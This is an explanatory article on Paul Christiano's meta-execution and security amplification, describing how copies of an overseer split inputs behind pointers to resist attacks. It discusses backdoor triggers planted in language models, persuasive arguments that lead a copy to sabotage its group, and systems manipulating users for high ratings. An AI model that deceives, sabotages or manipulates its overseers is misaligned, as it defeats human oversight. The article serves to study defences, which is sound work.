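# Meta-execution as a way to make an AI overseer harder to attack

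## The problem: inputs that corrupt every copy of an overseer

Meta-execution is a method for answering a question through many copies of one agent, each of which sees only small pieces of the input and the reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2016 as a way to protect overseers. An overseer is the person or model whose judgment developers use to train or check an AI system. Some inputs, such as skilful manipulation, may turn an overseer against the people who rely on its judgment. Christiano hoped that such an input would fail to do this if no copy read all of it. He later added that meta-execution cannot achieve this on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

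### Overseers and iterated amplification

Developers need a way to score a system's work in order to train it. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that neither can score, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single human can take in enough of the situation to judge whether the system acted well. The paper proposes iterated amplification, in which copies of the model in training help the human overseer.

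A round begins when a human, H, receives a question. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the current model, X, answers it. H does this a fixed number of times, reads the subanswers and writes an answer to the original question. This half of the round is called amplification, because H and the copies together can answer questions that X alone cannot. In the second half, called distillation, the developers train X to give the slower team's answers directly, in one step. The step from one model to the next can be written as Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ)).

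At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H and learns only what H can answer unaided. Once X can answer those easy questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H without anyone having to run the team.

Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the human. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The loop can therefore be stable and efficient. But because a program did the splitting, the experiments did not test whether humans can split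 up real questions, a limitation noted in the paper.

Paul Christiano already had a name for the ideal that this training approaches. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), he imagines a man, Hugh, who owns a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions. Nobody could build HCH, since training a model to match it exactly would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. It is still useful as a target for training and for asking whether that target is worth reaching.

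*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Chi Nguyen, 2019) gives an example of how such a tree divides a question. Someone asks a system with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. The top copy hands out subquestions, perhaps one about Rome's army and one about its roads, to copies that divide them again. At the bottom, a copy receives a question narrow enough to look up. Each copy higher up combines the few answers it receives and passes on the result. The top copy knows that the internet exists, but it writes its reply without reading any of the web pages the reply is based on.

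A team like this is safe only if its members stay cooperative in the sense Christiano calls "corrigible". A corrigible agent honestly tries to help the people in charge and to keep them able to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) writes that this includes helping people find out whether they built the right AI, keeping them informed about its behaviour, and leaving them in effective control of their resources. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to.

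Christiano argues that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would like the picture to improve. Small errors then shrink over time, so one can treat failure as a discrete event in which something knocks the agent out of its corrigible state. Talk of an agent's failure probability relies heavily on this argument, which he calls "not at all formal". He grants that an agent that learned corrigibility from training may still lose it on some occasions or some inputs. Self-repair doesn't protect against those failures because it depends on the agent still being corrigible.

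### Random lapses and shared weaknesses

Suppose each copy of an overseer loses its corrigibility at random, with a one-in-a-million chance per day. The risk is slight for a single copy, but it grows as copies are added to gain ability. If a million copies each work for a day on one problem, and any lapse spoils the final answer, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Engineers have long handled faults of this sort by doing everything three times and taking the majority result. A step then fails only if at least two of its three copies lapse. That happens about three times in a trillion, so the whole million-step job fails about three times in a million. Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining copies to reduce random failures. In his version, the copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and then vote on the proposals, because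 a hard question may have many good answers and three sound copies may each reach a different one. The copies need to be roughly equal in ability, since a lapsed copy that was much cleverer than the others could lead them astray.

A majority vote among copies also needs their lapses to be independent, and an input that all the copies share can destroy that independence. Nguyen illustrates this with a character, Kim, who almost never steals just for fun. If a majority of Kim copies must approve any theft, one copy's stray impulse isn't enough. But Kim will always steal when Kim's crush asks, so if the crush asks every copy, they will all approve.

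An attack is an input, like the crush's request, that consistently makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. Voting among copies makes failure more likely when the attack is strong. If each copy independently fails on a given input with probability p, a majority of three fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only when p is below one half. At p = 0.9, voting raises the chance of failure to 0.972.

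A system may come across such an input by accident while reading, without an attacker. The input might also arise within the tree of copies. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it suggested that the tree might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when the chain of questions never ends. He replied that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out.

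### The goal of security amplification

On 26 October 2016, Christiano posed the problem of defending against attacks as one of "security amplification". The goal is to use a policy A, a rule for how an agent responds to each input, to build a policy A⁺ that is significantly more secure. If A runs in a second, A⁺ may take a day and call A as often as that time allows. Meta-execution was his candidate method for building A⁺.

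Christiano defined the security of a policy as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. He defined "behaves badly" only loosely, as something like failing to do even roughly what people want, and expected practical work to use a definition suited to the task. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, compares security amplification with reliability amplification. Reliability amplification takes agents that answer a question correctly some of the time, say 80%, and combines them to make the correct answer as likely as one wishes. Security amplification reduces the set of questions that make the combined system "go insane".

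Christiano preferred to consider how hard bad inputs are to find rather than simply count them. Suppose one input in a billion is bad. Someone who draws inputs at random will almost never encounter one, but a search through a trillion candidates will include about a thousand. If those inputs are bad because they win the overseer's approval without deserving it, a search for high approval will rank them at the top. The risk therefore depends on how much effort an attacker or optimising process needs to find the first input that works. If that effort is exponentially large, nobody will encounter a bad input in practice, however many exist.

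Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the effort needed to attack the system. If every round doubles that effort, twenty rounds make an attack about a million times harder. If each round merely added the original amount of effort again, twenty rounds would make it 21 times harder, and a determined attacker could keep up. Christiano acknowledged that difficulty is not really a single number, because an input may be hard to find in one way and easy in another. He required that at least one reasonable notion of difficulty rise steeply.

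The starting agent must already be fairly secure. If random inputs often make A fail, the pieces that make up A⁺ will fail too, and Christiano expected no method to help. He thought humans meet this requirement, since other humans cannot reliably exploit a careful person. That judgment is about attackers of human ability, so amplification would still have to increase the agent's security fast enough to hold off much stronger ones.

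### Why a strong search makes the problem urgent

The problem arises when developers optimise a system hard against human judgment. People fall for tricks, give in to threats and misread badly designed screens. Christiano takes computer security as evidence that any complicated system has many such weaknesses, in people as well as machines. A model that imitates a human competently will make the same mistakes on the same inputs. A powerful search for whatever the human or the model approves of will then tend to settle on those inputs, because it selects for high scores whether or not they are deserved. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction, which may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

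Security amplification was meant to remove, in stages, the weaknesses a model inherits from the human it learns from. Developers would first train a model on a human's judgment, weaknesses included. They would then combine copies of the model into a more secure system, train a new model on that system, and repeat. The models would not need to become more capable, only less vulnerable. If the process worked, developers could use a fairly weak but trustworthy model to score the results of a very extensive search, and benefit from the search without it exploiting flaws in the scoring model. Christiano considered this one of the most plausible ways to use such searches safely.

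### The limits Christiano set

The process can remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training adds others, because a learned model may fail on inputs that a person would handle easily. For example, an image classifier that is right 99% of the time may confidently mislabel a picture that any child could name. A given model may also be unable to represent or learn some secure policies. Christiano left both problems to other methods.

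He leaves the task of protecting an overseer from the model it is training to what he calls informed oversight, not to security amplification. Informed oversight means the overseer's checks on what the model is doing and why. Zhu compares these checks to a boss questioning an employee closely about a report, or a tax auditor going through a company's expenses. The overseer is the amplified system, which is stronger than the model it is training. It examines the model's reasons thoroughly, but only on randomly chosen occasions because each examination takes substantial resources, and it imposes a heavy penalty if it finds subversion.

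Security amplification depends on these checks because they make distillation trustworthy, and distillation keeps the computation for repeated rounds manageable. If A takes one second and A⁺ spends a day calling A, then A⁺ makes up to 86,400 calls. A second round that made as many calls to A⁺ itself, instead of to a fast model of it, would take 86,400 days of computation, or more than 230 years. The checks require the model to explain its reasoning in a form that the overseer can follow. Zhu describes producing such explanations as a major open problem, both for Christiano's programme and for AI safety generally.

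## How a meta-execution run works

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano lists five things that his plan for security needs. The first is a way to break a question into pieces, which meta-execution provides. Copies of the starting agent, A, answer a long series of small questions about what should happen next. Their answers together produce the decision, though no copy ever faces all of it directly.

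### Messages and pointers

Everything in a run is either a message or an agent. A message is a short text that may contain pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or agents. A copy that receives a message can read the text and see any pointers in it, but it doesn't see what a pointer stands for unless it chooses to look.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, an organisation that worked on dividing up thinking tasks, illustrates meta-execution with a multiplication. One worker needs to know 300 × 5,019 and sends the question to a second worker, with a pointer in place of each number. The second worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" and can open #2 to find 5,019, or pass #1 unopened to a third worker and ask whether it equals 1.

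Messages can point to messages that contain further pointers, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size. Ought uses the example of sorting a list with a million elements. No worker has time to read such a list, and without pointers nobody could assign the task. With pointers, a short message can describe the list as a first element, [green], followed by the remaining elements, [purple]. [purple] points to another message of the same form, and so on down to the last element.

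If a copy leaves a pointer closed, the pointer's contents cannot affect what the copy does. A worker who opens neither #1 nor #2 will respond the same way whether #1 stands for 300 or for a page of skilful manipulation. Ought uses this to save labour, because a response chosen without opening a pointer can be reused whatever the pointer contains. Christiano's hopes for security depend on the same property.

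Even with pointers, one worker can still do all the reading. In another of Ought's examples, a worker has to summarise a novel, which the system stores as a chain of messages that each hold a few words and a pointer to the rest. The worker can open one message after another, and the opened messages stay in view, so with enough time one worker could read the whole book. A secure run therefore needs a limit on how much one copy has in view. Christiano has each copy see only a few messages at any time, and Ought proposes limiting the visible part of a worker's workspace to a fixed size.

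### The opening question and the four operations

A run begins with one message: "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The label [blue] stands for whatever the system has just received, such as a user's request. The label [red] stands for what the system remembers from earlier. The first copy sees this question and the two labels, and nothing else. It can then do four things:

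- Look at another part of the tree, by following a pointer to a message that is not yet in view.
- Spawn a new agent, which gives the copy a pointer to that agent.
- Send a message to an agent and see the reply.
- Reply and stop. The reply goes to whoever asked the question, and the first copy's reply determines what the whole system does.

A copy can put pointers it has never opened into the messages it sends. It can also build a new message inside the one it is sending. For example, it might ask for the smallest element in (the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]). The words in parentheses become a separate message, and the recipient sees only a pointer to it.

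Christiano implemented these operations in *alba*, the code for his wider training scheme, and anyone can play the part of a copy by typing commands. The `view` command is for looking, and `reply` is for stopping. The `ask` command spawns an agent and sends it a question, while `ask@` sends a question to an existing agent. The `reflect` command gives a copy a pointer to itself, which it can include in a message if another agent asks who it is. Labels are local, so the message labelled #1 for one copy may have a different number for another.

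Christiano wrote the program to state exactly how the proposal would work. It does not contain a powerful AI. He called the system theoretical and warned that it had "deal-breaking problems" that would leave it unaligned if anyone used it with a powerful AI.

### Why messages and agents never change

Operations never alter an existing message. If a copy asks an agent to sort the list [purple], it gets a reply such as "the sorted version is [black]", and [purple] still refers to the unsorted list. The tree for [black] may share branches with the tree for [purple].

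Agents work the same way. Christiano assumes that A is a program, so the system can store A's state before and after every exchange. If a copy sends a question to agent @7, the answer comes from a new agent, @8, which remembers the exchange. The copy can continue the conversation with @8, or go back to @7, which has no memory of the first question, and ask it a different one.

Nobody can store and restart a person like this, so for trials with people, Ought suggests that a new worker take over from the written workspace each time. Anything the previous worker did not write down is lost, so the notes have to be good enough to put the new worker in roughly the same frame of mind.

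Programmers call a design "functional" when each step computes a new value without changing the old ones. Christiano compares his design to Lisp, a programming language known for this style. Many other designs might seem to work equally well, because very simple machines can carry out any computation. Ought points out that workers with pointers and subquestions could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each worker would perform one step and need to see only the current position on the tape.

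Christiano preferred the functional design because it makes good behaviour easy to specify. Data never changes, so a copy only needs to answer its question accurately and helpfully. Ought similarly says that a worker should return whatever most helps the agent that asked. If copies could overwrite shared data, a copy would need to know which other copies use an entry and what they expect to find there before changing it. These conventions differ between programs, and the starting agent would have to understand them from the outset. Christiano therefore saw little room to vary the scheme without making it "much uglier", although he invited others to suggest a comparably natural design.

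A drawback of the functional design is that nobody can revise a reply once a copy has sent it. The copy that asked can ask again, but if it does not notice a mistake, it builds the mistake into its own answer. Ought sketches an alternative in which every workspace stays open. Workers keep making small improvements, and each change marks the answers that depend on it as out of date. This allows later correction, but somebody must decide which workspace to improve next, and Ought offers only a "best guess" about how to divide the computation. Christiano argues against designs that allow changes because they need extra rules.

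### The budget

A run could go on forever if copies kept asking questions, so Christiano gives the first copy a budget of operations, such as 10⁹. A copy uses one operation each time it looks at a message or sends one. When it sends a question, it must also transfer part of its remaining budget to the recipient, which returns whatever it does not use.

Suppose a copy has 1,000 operations left and sends a question with a budget of 300. Sending the question uses one operation, so the copy keeps 699. If the recipient uses 120 operations, it returns the other 180 with its answer, and the first copy continues with 879. A copy that runs out must reply immediately. It may use an error message to explain why it ran out and to request more operations.

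The looks and messages in the whole tree can therefore never outnumber the operations in the opening budget. This removes the endless chains of questions that leave HCH without a single definite answer. But the budget does little to stop one copy from reading too much, because a copy with a large allowance could use all of it on looking. The separate limit on what a copy has in view has to prevent this.

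### Reading out the answer

The first copy's reply is itself a message and may consist mostly of pointers, so the system still has to turn it into an action, such as printing text on a screen. It does this by asking what string of characters the agent should output, and then what state the agent should end up in. The state needs no further processing because the system stores states as messages. This state becomes [red] when the next input arrives and a new run begins.

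To identify the string, the system asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and repeats this on the rest until nothing is left. To identify a character, it asks for the character's ASCII code, the number computers use to represent it. To identify a number, it asks whether the number is zero and then whether it is even or odd.

Suppose the agent should output the word "no". The letter "n" has the code 110. Halving it repeatedly, rounding down each time, gives 55, 27, 13, 6, 3, 1 and finally zero. Asking whether each number from 110 to 1 is even or odd gives the answers even, odd, odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Written as 0 for even and 1 for odd, and read from last to first, these answers give 1101110, which is 110 in binary.

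Every question of this kind can be put as a yes-or-no question. If a copy replies with anything else, the system repeats the question. A simple program can therefore carry out the decision without interpreting language, and the copies can produce a long text that none of them has read in full.

### The three parts of the scheme

Christiano sums up meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection. Annotated functional programming is his name for computing with immutable messages that mix ordinary language and pointers.

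Strong HCH is a more powerful version of the tree of humans described earlier. In the weaker version, a person asks a copy a question, gets an answer and has no further contact with it. In strong HCH, the person can ask follow-up questions, and messages can contain pointers to agents as well as to other messages. Ought gives the example of asking one agent to have two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments.

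Pointers affect what such a tree can achieve. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what problem ten levels of people could solve if each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

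Follow-up questions also make it possible to bypass the division of labour. A copy could keep sending questions to the same agent, always addressing the latest version, which remembers everything so far. That agent would then do most of the thinking alone, and over a long conversation it could read as much as an ordinary overseer. Designers could instruct copies not to do this, or count the whole conversation towards the limit on what an agent may see. Either rule would remove some of the ability that follow-up questions add.

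### What the indirection adds

The role of the level of indirection is harder to identify. Liam Donovan, on the discussion forum LessWrong, guessed that without it, a run would start from the specific question that someone wants answered instead of the general question of what the agent should do. He also suggested that the other two parts mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure.

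In Ought's description, a worker without indirection reads the actual question and chooses an action, such as asking a subquestion. With indirection, the system places the question behind a pointer and asks a team of workers "What action should we take in context #1?", so no worker is given the original question directly.

In Ought's illustration, the team finds that #1 stands for a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. #2 stands for a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5. #4 is "R", and the next letter is "e". By continuing like this, the workers can identify the first word without any of them seeing the second. Ought writes that if reading the whole question would have made a worker malfunction, the team may be able to avoid this by analysing the question piece by piece.

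With the indirection, the question and the system's memory both start behind pointers. Pointers alone would hide only what the question's writer chose to hide, and the first copy would still read the question itself, which may be the attack. People or models still ultimately make every choice, but they choose how to examine the question without reading the whole question.

Donovan's second guess is right about the main purpose of the indirection, although the parts overlap. The pointers that do the hiding are part of annotated functional programming. The indirection also makes the system more capable by letting it handle a question too long for any single copy to read.

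### A sentence divided among copies

In a 2018 online discussion, a participant chose an English sentence for its subtle ambiguity and asked Christiano to show how copies would work out its meaning. The sentence begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time".

Christiano's example starts after the copies have established what kind of task they face. A copy is asked what the sentence with the list of words [X] means. The label [X] stands for twenty words, which the copy does not look at.

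The copy first tries every way of cutting the list in two. Twenty words allow nineteen cuts, and each cut gives a pointer [a] to the words before it and a pointer [b] to the words after it. One cut falls after "class", so [a] stands for the first eight words and [b] for the other twelve. The subject of the sentence ends there, but the copy does not need to know this, because it relies on later judgments of plausibility to favour the good cuts.

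For each cut, the copy asks another agent for the most plausible meanings of the phrase with words [a] and how plausible each one is. It asks the same about [b]. The agents that receive these questions can cut their own phrases in two and ask again, so working through the full tree takes exponential time. The cutting stops at single words. A copy that receives a list containing only "undisciplined" opens it, reads the word and replies with its possible meanings. Other copies may check whether a phrase such as "sit still" is an idiom, for instance by searching a database for sentences that use it.

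When the answers return, the copy at the top has a list, [L], of pairs, each with one meaning of the first half and one meaning of the second. The copy then asks what the two phrases could mean together for each pair, and how plausible each combination is.

A copy combines the two halves using pointers. Christiano describes the first half roughly as a noun phrase that refers to [y] and whose use implies [x]. The second half is a verb phrase that attributes the property [w] to the noun and whose use implies [z]. He did not write out what these labels stand for, but [y] might be certain badly behaved pupils, [x] the fact that the man in question has a class, [w] being unable to stay seated for more than a few seconds, and [z] the fact that the speaker is describing the past. A copy can now write a new message describing a phrase whose use implies [x], [z] and that [y] has the property [w].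 It can do this without opening any of the four labels, as long as it knows how a noun phrase and a verb phrase fit together.

The table sets out what four of the copies see when they work in this way.

| Task of the copy | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meaning of the sentence | Its question, and pointers to the word list, the two halves and the possible meanings | Any of the twenty words |
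| Find the meaning of the first half | Its question and a pointer to a list of words | The eight words in the list, and the other half of the sentence |
| Find the meaning of one word | The word "undisciplined" | The other nineteen words |
| Combine two meanings | A noun phrase that refers to [y] and a verb phrase that attributes [w] | The original words, and what [y] and [w] stand for |

Copies need more than grammar to judge whether a combined meaning is plausible. Christiano suggests they could ask what would follow if the statement were true, which other expressions would have conveyed the same idea, and how likely anyone would be to want to express it. To answer such questions, some copies must open parts of the meaning and think about children and classrooms, though they can do this one part at a time.

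The procedure yields the more obvious reading, that some particular pupils could not sit still. The participant also had in mind a second reading, that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano thought the copies would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the second. They might come across an unusual idiom while searching a very large database, or search through similar meanings that a speaker could have confused with the first. The example therefore explains in detail how the copies handle routine grammar but only outlines how they would notice a subtlety, which makes translation a natural objection to the scheme.

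Pieces can be larger than a single word. Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano described a copy that reads the whole expression "something you design for the present" and replies with a possible meaning made of nested pointers. He gave this as an example of useful work on inputs that are "small enough to be safe". The rules of meta-execution do not set this size, so whoever builds the system has to decide how much text one copy may read.

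## Christiano's first argument: three kinds of attack

In 2016, Christiano looked for an obstruction, a type of weakness that would remain about as easy to exploit after a round of amplification as before it, rather than trying to prove that meta-execution makes an overseer safer. He considered three candidates: a phrase that makes the agent malfunction as soon as it reads it, an argument that persuades more than it should, and an intuition that nobody can examine. He said in advance that he could not argue convincingly that meta-execution would handle any of them, only explain why he found it plausible.

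### What the attacker controls

When an overseer reads a whole input, an attacker who wrote it has chosen every word the overseer reads and their order. In a meta-execution run, the attacker has this control only over what is read by the copies that open small pieces of the input. All the other copies read messages that copies have written. The attacker's input still influences those messages, but so does the care the copies take in writing them.

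Each copy tries to protect later copies by not writing anything that would exploit their weaknesses. It can keep a message short and plain, or give a pointer to doubtful material instead of including it. The reasoning is also spread over many copies, so an attacker can't lead any one of them through a long train of thought. The attacker can corrupt a copy that never opens the input only by getting careful copies to write the harmful message themselves. Christiano hoped this would take much more work.

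However, the copies don't know which messages are dangerous, so they can only take general care. Their care also doesn't protect a copy that opens a piece of the original input. That copy is protected only by the piece being small. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the effort an attack takes, but he didn't estimate how much effort the copies' care would add.

Christiano's main doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the copies aligned. If it could, he saw a "reasonable chance" that it would also improve security, though he expected this to be hard to verify.

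### A magic phrase

Suppose an agent fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". A strong enough team of its copies might eventually discover this weakness and guard against it. Christiano did not count that as a solution, because a weak agent could not find the weakness in a reasonable time. A clever attacker may also know phrases that the defenders never find, so the defence has to work against a phrase that none of the copies knows about.

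Language models can have weaknesses like this. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted 250 documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This kind of planted weakness is called a backdoor. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

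Pointers are the first part of Christiano's defence. As with the sentence about the undisciplined children, the copies divide the text into words and build up its meaning without opening every label. One message might state that [x] has the property [y]. Opening [y] gives "does not satisfy the property [z]", and opening [z] gives "is currently performing action [w]". The copy that handles the "not" doesn't need to know what [w] is, so the group can work out that somebody is not playing solitaire without any copy reading the words "not playing solitaire" together.

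Christiano also considered a harder version, in which the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. If it saw the letters one at a time, it might get as far as "not playing so", imagine a few ways to continue, think of "solitaire" and fail. The pieces would then have to be small enough that a copy couldn't guess the rest.

The copies also write messages, and one might write the magic phrase by accident or because the input led it to. Christiano therefore wanted them to choose their wording partly at random. An attacker who knows the phrase would then have to create a situation in which the copies are likely to write those exact words despite the randomness. This works only if the phrase is unusual. Christiano thought that an agent that fails whenever it reads a phrase as common as "one more" probably could not be made secure, because it was not secure enough to start with.

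In a long run, even an unusual phrase may turn up by chance. For example, if the copies write 1,000 sentences and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing the phrase, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Christiano could accept this because reliability amplification is meant to deal with random failures. If three copies vote at every step, each reading its own randomly worded version of the sentence, the chance of any failure over the 1,000 steps falls to about 0.3%. The random wording can therefore let the phrase through occasionally, but it has to prevent the attacker from making the phrase likely at any one step, because voting doesn't help against an input that makes most copies fail.

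Experiments with backdoors suggest how much separating the words helps. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" set off the planted behaviour 99.23% of the time, while "seriously" alone did so 20.94% of the time. Splitting the phrase weakened the attack considerably, but a copy that fails about a fifth of the time when given a single trigger word is still far less reliable than the illustration assumes. The failure rate could be higher if more of the trigger's words stayed together.

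Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that incomplete, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor at high rates. In some models a single token, which is a word or part of a word, is enough. If the attacker's input contains that token, whichever copy opens it will fail, however carefully the others choose their words. The copies could split the input into letters instead, but that would take more work. Approximate triggers also make random wording less effective, because more of the possible wordings are dangerous. Christiano never expected security amplification to remove weaknesses that come from training, as these backdoors do. But they show that a phrase can be dangerous in many forms, which his example leaves out.

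Random wording also requires copies that can vary what they write. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to open-ended requests. The same phrases recurred word for word, both among one model's answers and across models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this shows. The earlier paper treated two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded it. The critique also found that prompting reliably makes a model's answers more diverse, though it leaves open whether the models are too alike. Copies with suitable instructions could therefore probably vary their wording to some extent, but an attacker would look for the inputs on which they vary least.

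Handling every word of a thousand-word message with this much care sounds as if it would take a lot of computation. Christiano answered that a single round doesn't have to do everything. One round can divide the message into sentences and give each sentence to an agent, and another can make the handling of sentences safer by dividing them into words. The copies can take more care when their tasks are smaller.

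### An unreasonably persuasive argument

Some attacks work through their meaning, so handling the individual words differently won't stop them. *Universality and security amplification* illustrates an attack with a clever argument that convinces a copy of Christiano to sabotage the group's work.

Hearing arguments that humans make may usually make the starting agent's beliefs more accurate. But an intelligence much more powerful than a human might find arguments that could convince the agent of almost anything. Christiano needed to explain what is wrong with being convinced by them. If you learn that you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, you might as well believe X now. But if you fully understood how the argument would persuade you and did not think it should, there would be something wrong with your evaluation.

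Christiano proposes dividing up the evaluation too. A copy receives the question "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and tries to answer it without unpacking all three. For example, it might ask other copies about the form of each statement and learn that [a] is "all [p] are [q]", [b] is "all [q] are [r]" and [x] is "all [p] are [r]". The conclusion follows whatever [p], [q] and [r] stand for, so nothing persuasive about them can affect the copy's answer.

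The copies may still accept a bad argument, and Christiano saw two ways this could happen. First, a copy may ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and wrongly get a yes because that step is itself unreasonably convincing. The step can then be divided again, just as a sentence can be divided into words. Second, a copy may look at an outline of the whole argument and misjudge whether its steps should have convinced anyone. Making the individual steps safer doesn't correct this second mistake, which worried Christiano more because an argument might stay convincing at every level of inspection.

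Experiments with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, test whether hiding the content helps. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 language models. In one example, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Twelve of the models were more accurate when a syllogism's validity matched the plausibility of its conclusion, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points.

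That gap is a poor measure of how much content misleads a model. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which logic and plausibility agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they conflicted. A model that called everything invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second without considering the content.

A better test in the same paper kept the form of the syllogisms but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons". Two of the weaker models changed their verdicts on nearly a quarter of the syllogisms, while the four most accurate changed theirs on at most 3.5%. Hiding the content could therefore help a weak overseer, but it would make little difference to a strong one on arguments this simple.

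*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Christiano's procedure. A language model replaced the terms of each syllogism with letters, and an ordinary program then checked the result against a list of the 24 valid forms, out of 256 possible ones. On English arguments, accuracy rose from 98.43% for the model alone to 100%, and the measured influence of content fell from 2.13 to zero.

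The method did less well on arguments in several languages that also contained irrelevant sentences, where accuracy was 90.63%. The model sometimes treated an irrelevant sentence as a premise, so the program received the wrong argument to check. This is an example of Christiano's bad step, and it occurs where the system reads the content. The model that replaces the terms reads the whole argument, so a persuasive text could still affect it. Meta-execution would have to divide that step among copies as well.

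Syllogisms are also an unusually favourable case, because their validity depends only on form. Most arguments about what to do rest on premises that may be false or only probable. To judge whether "all [p] are [q]" is true, someone has to inspect what [p] and [q] contain, and a skilful persuader would focus on making a false premise believable. Christiano thought people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuitions, and that these would be more accurate. But he admitted that copies might well be unable to evaluate arguments this way and have to read them directly.

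### An intuition that cannot be broken down

Dividing a question has to stop somewhere, and Christiano imagines it stopping at questions that a person can understand within twenty seconds and answer by intuition, without being able to explain the answer further. Most of these answers may be right, but a few may be very wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture may make a person panic and respond irrationally. An attacker could arrange the problem so that the most important decisions depend on these faulty intuitions.

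Christiano suggested four safeguards, all of which work on the reasoning around the intuition:

- Ask the question in many randomly varied versions, in case the trouble lies in one formulation.
- Examine the question and its meaning abstractly, looking for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here.
- Treat the intuitive answer as one piece of evidence among others.
- Compare the answers to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the whole set.

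The first and last of these should work well against a flaw that depends on details. If a person panics at one description of a thought experiment but answers calmly when the names and numbers change, the panic stands out. They help much less if the flaw is in the intuition itself, because every version then produces the same mistake and the agreement looks like confirmation. Twenty versions of a question may also provide much less than twenty independent opinions from language models. *Artificial Hivemind* found that paraphrases of the same request led to answers with word-for-word overlaps.

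The abstract examination can catch some of these cases, since a copy can learn that a question involves torture and extreme stakes without working through the details. But the copy needs to know which features make intuition unreliable, and an attacker may have found one that nobody else has noticed.

If the copy that makes the decision treats the answer as evidence, it doesn't have to consider the thought experiment itself. It learns only that another copy considered [t] and concluded that doing X is extraordinarily important. Christiano called this "compelling but not overwhelming evidence". It may still be enough for the attacker if the claimed stakes are high. Suppose the claim is that X matters a million times more than anything else the copy could do, and the copy gives this a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. If the copy multiplies importance by probability, X still comes out a thousand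 times more important than the alternatives. The safeguard therefore also needs a rule that limits how far one unexplained intuition can dominate a decision, which Christiano did not supply.

He was not sure on what grounds anyone could call an intuition a vulnerability if it passed all four checks. An answer that holds up under rewording, inspection and comparison might reflect what the person values. He added that it was "not obvious that we should rest comfortably at this point". The checks can show that an intuition is stable, but it could still be wrong, particularly if the copies doing the checking share it.

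### The tests Christiano proposed

Christiano considered these arguments vague and wanted experiments to settle the matter. The experiments could begin immediately, without powerful AI, because people can play the part of the copies. He had already spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him considerably more optimistic about his claims, though he remained unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

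In one of two tests Christiano proposed, people evaluate arguments or make decisions abstractly, and experimenters check whether the results are at least as good as when people look at the material directly. This measures whether people can still do useful work when a task is divided, which researchers later tested in experiments.

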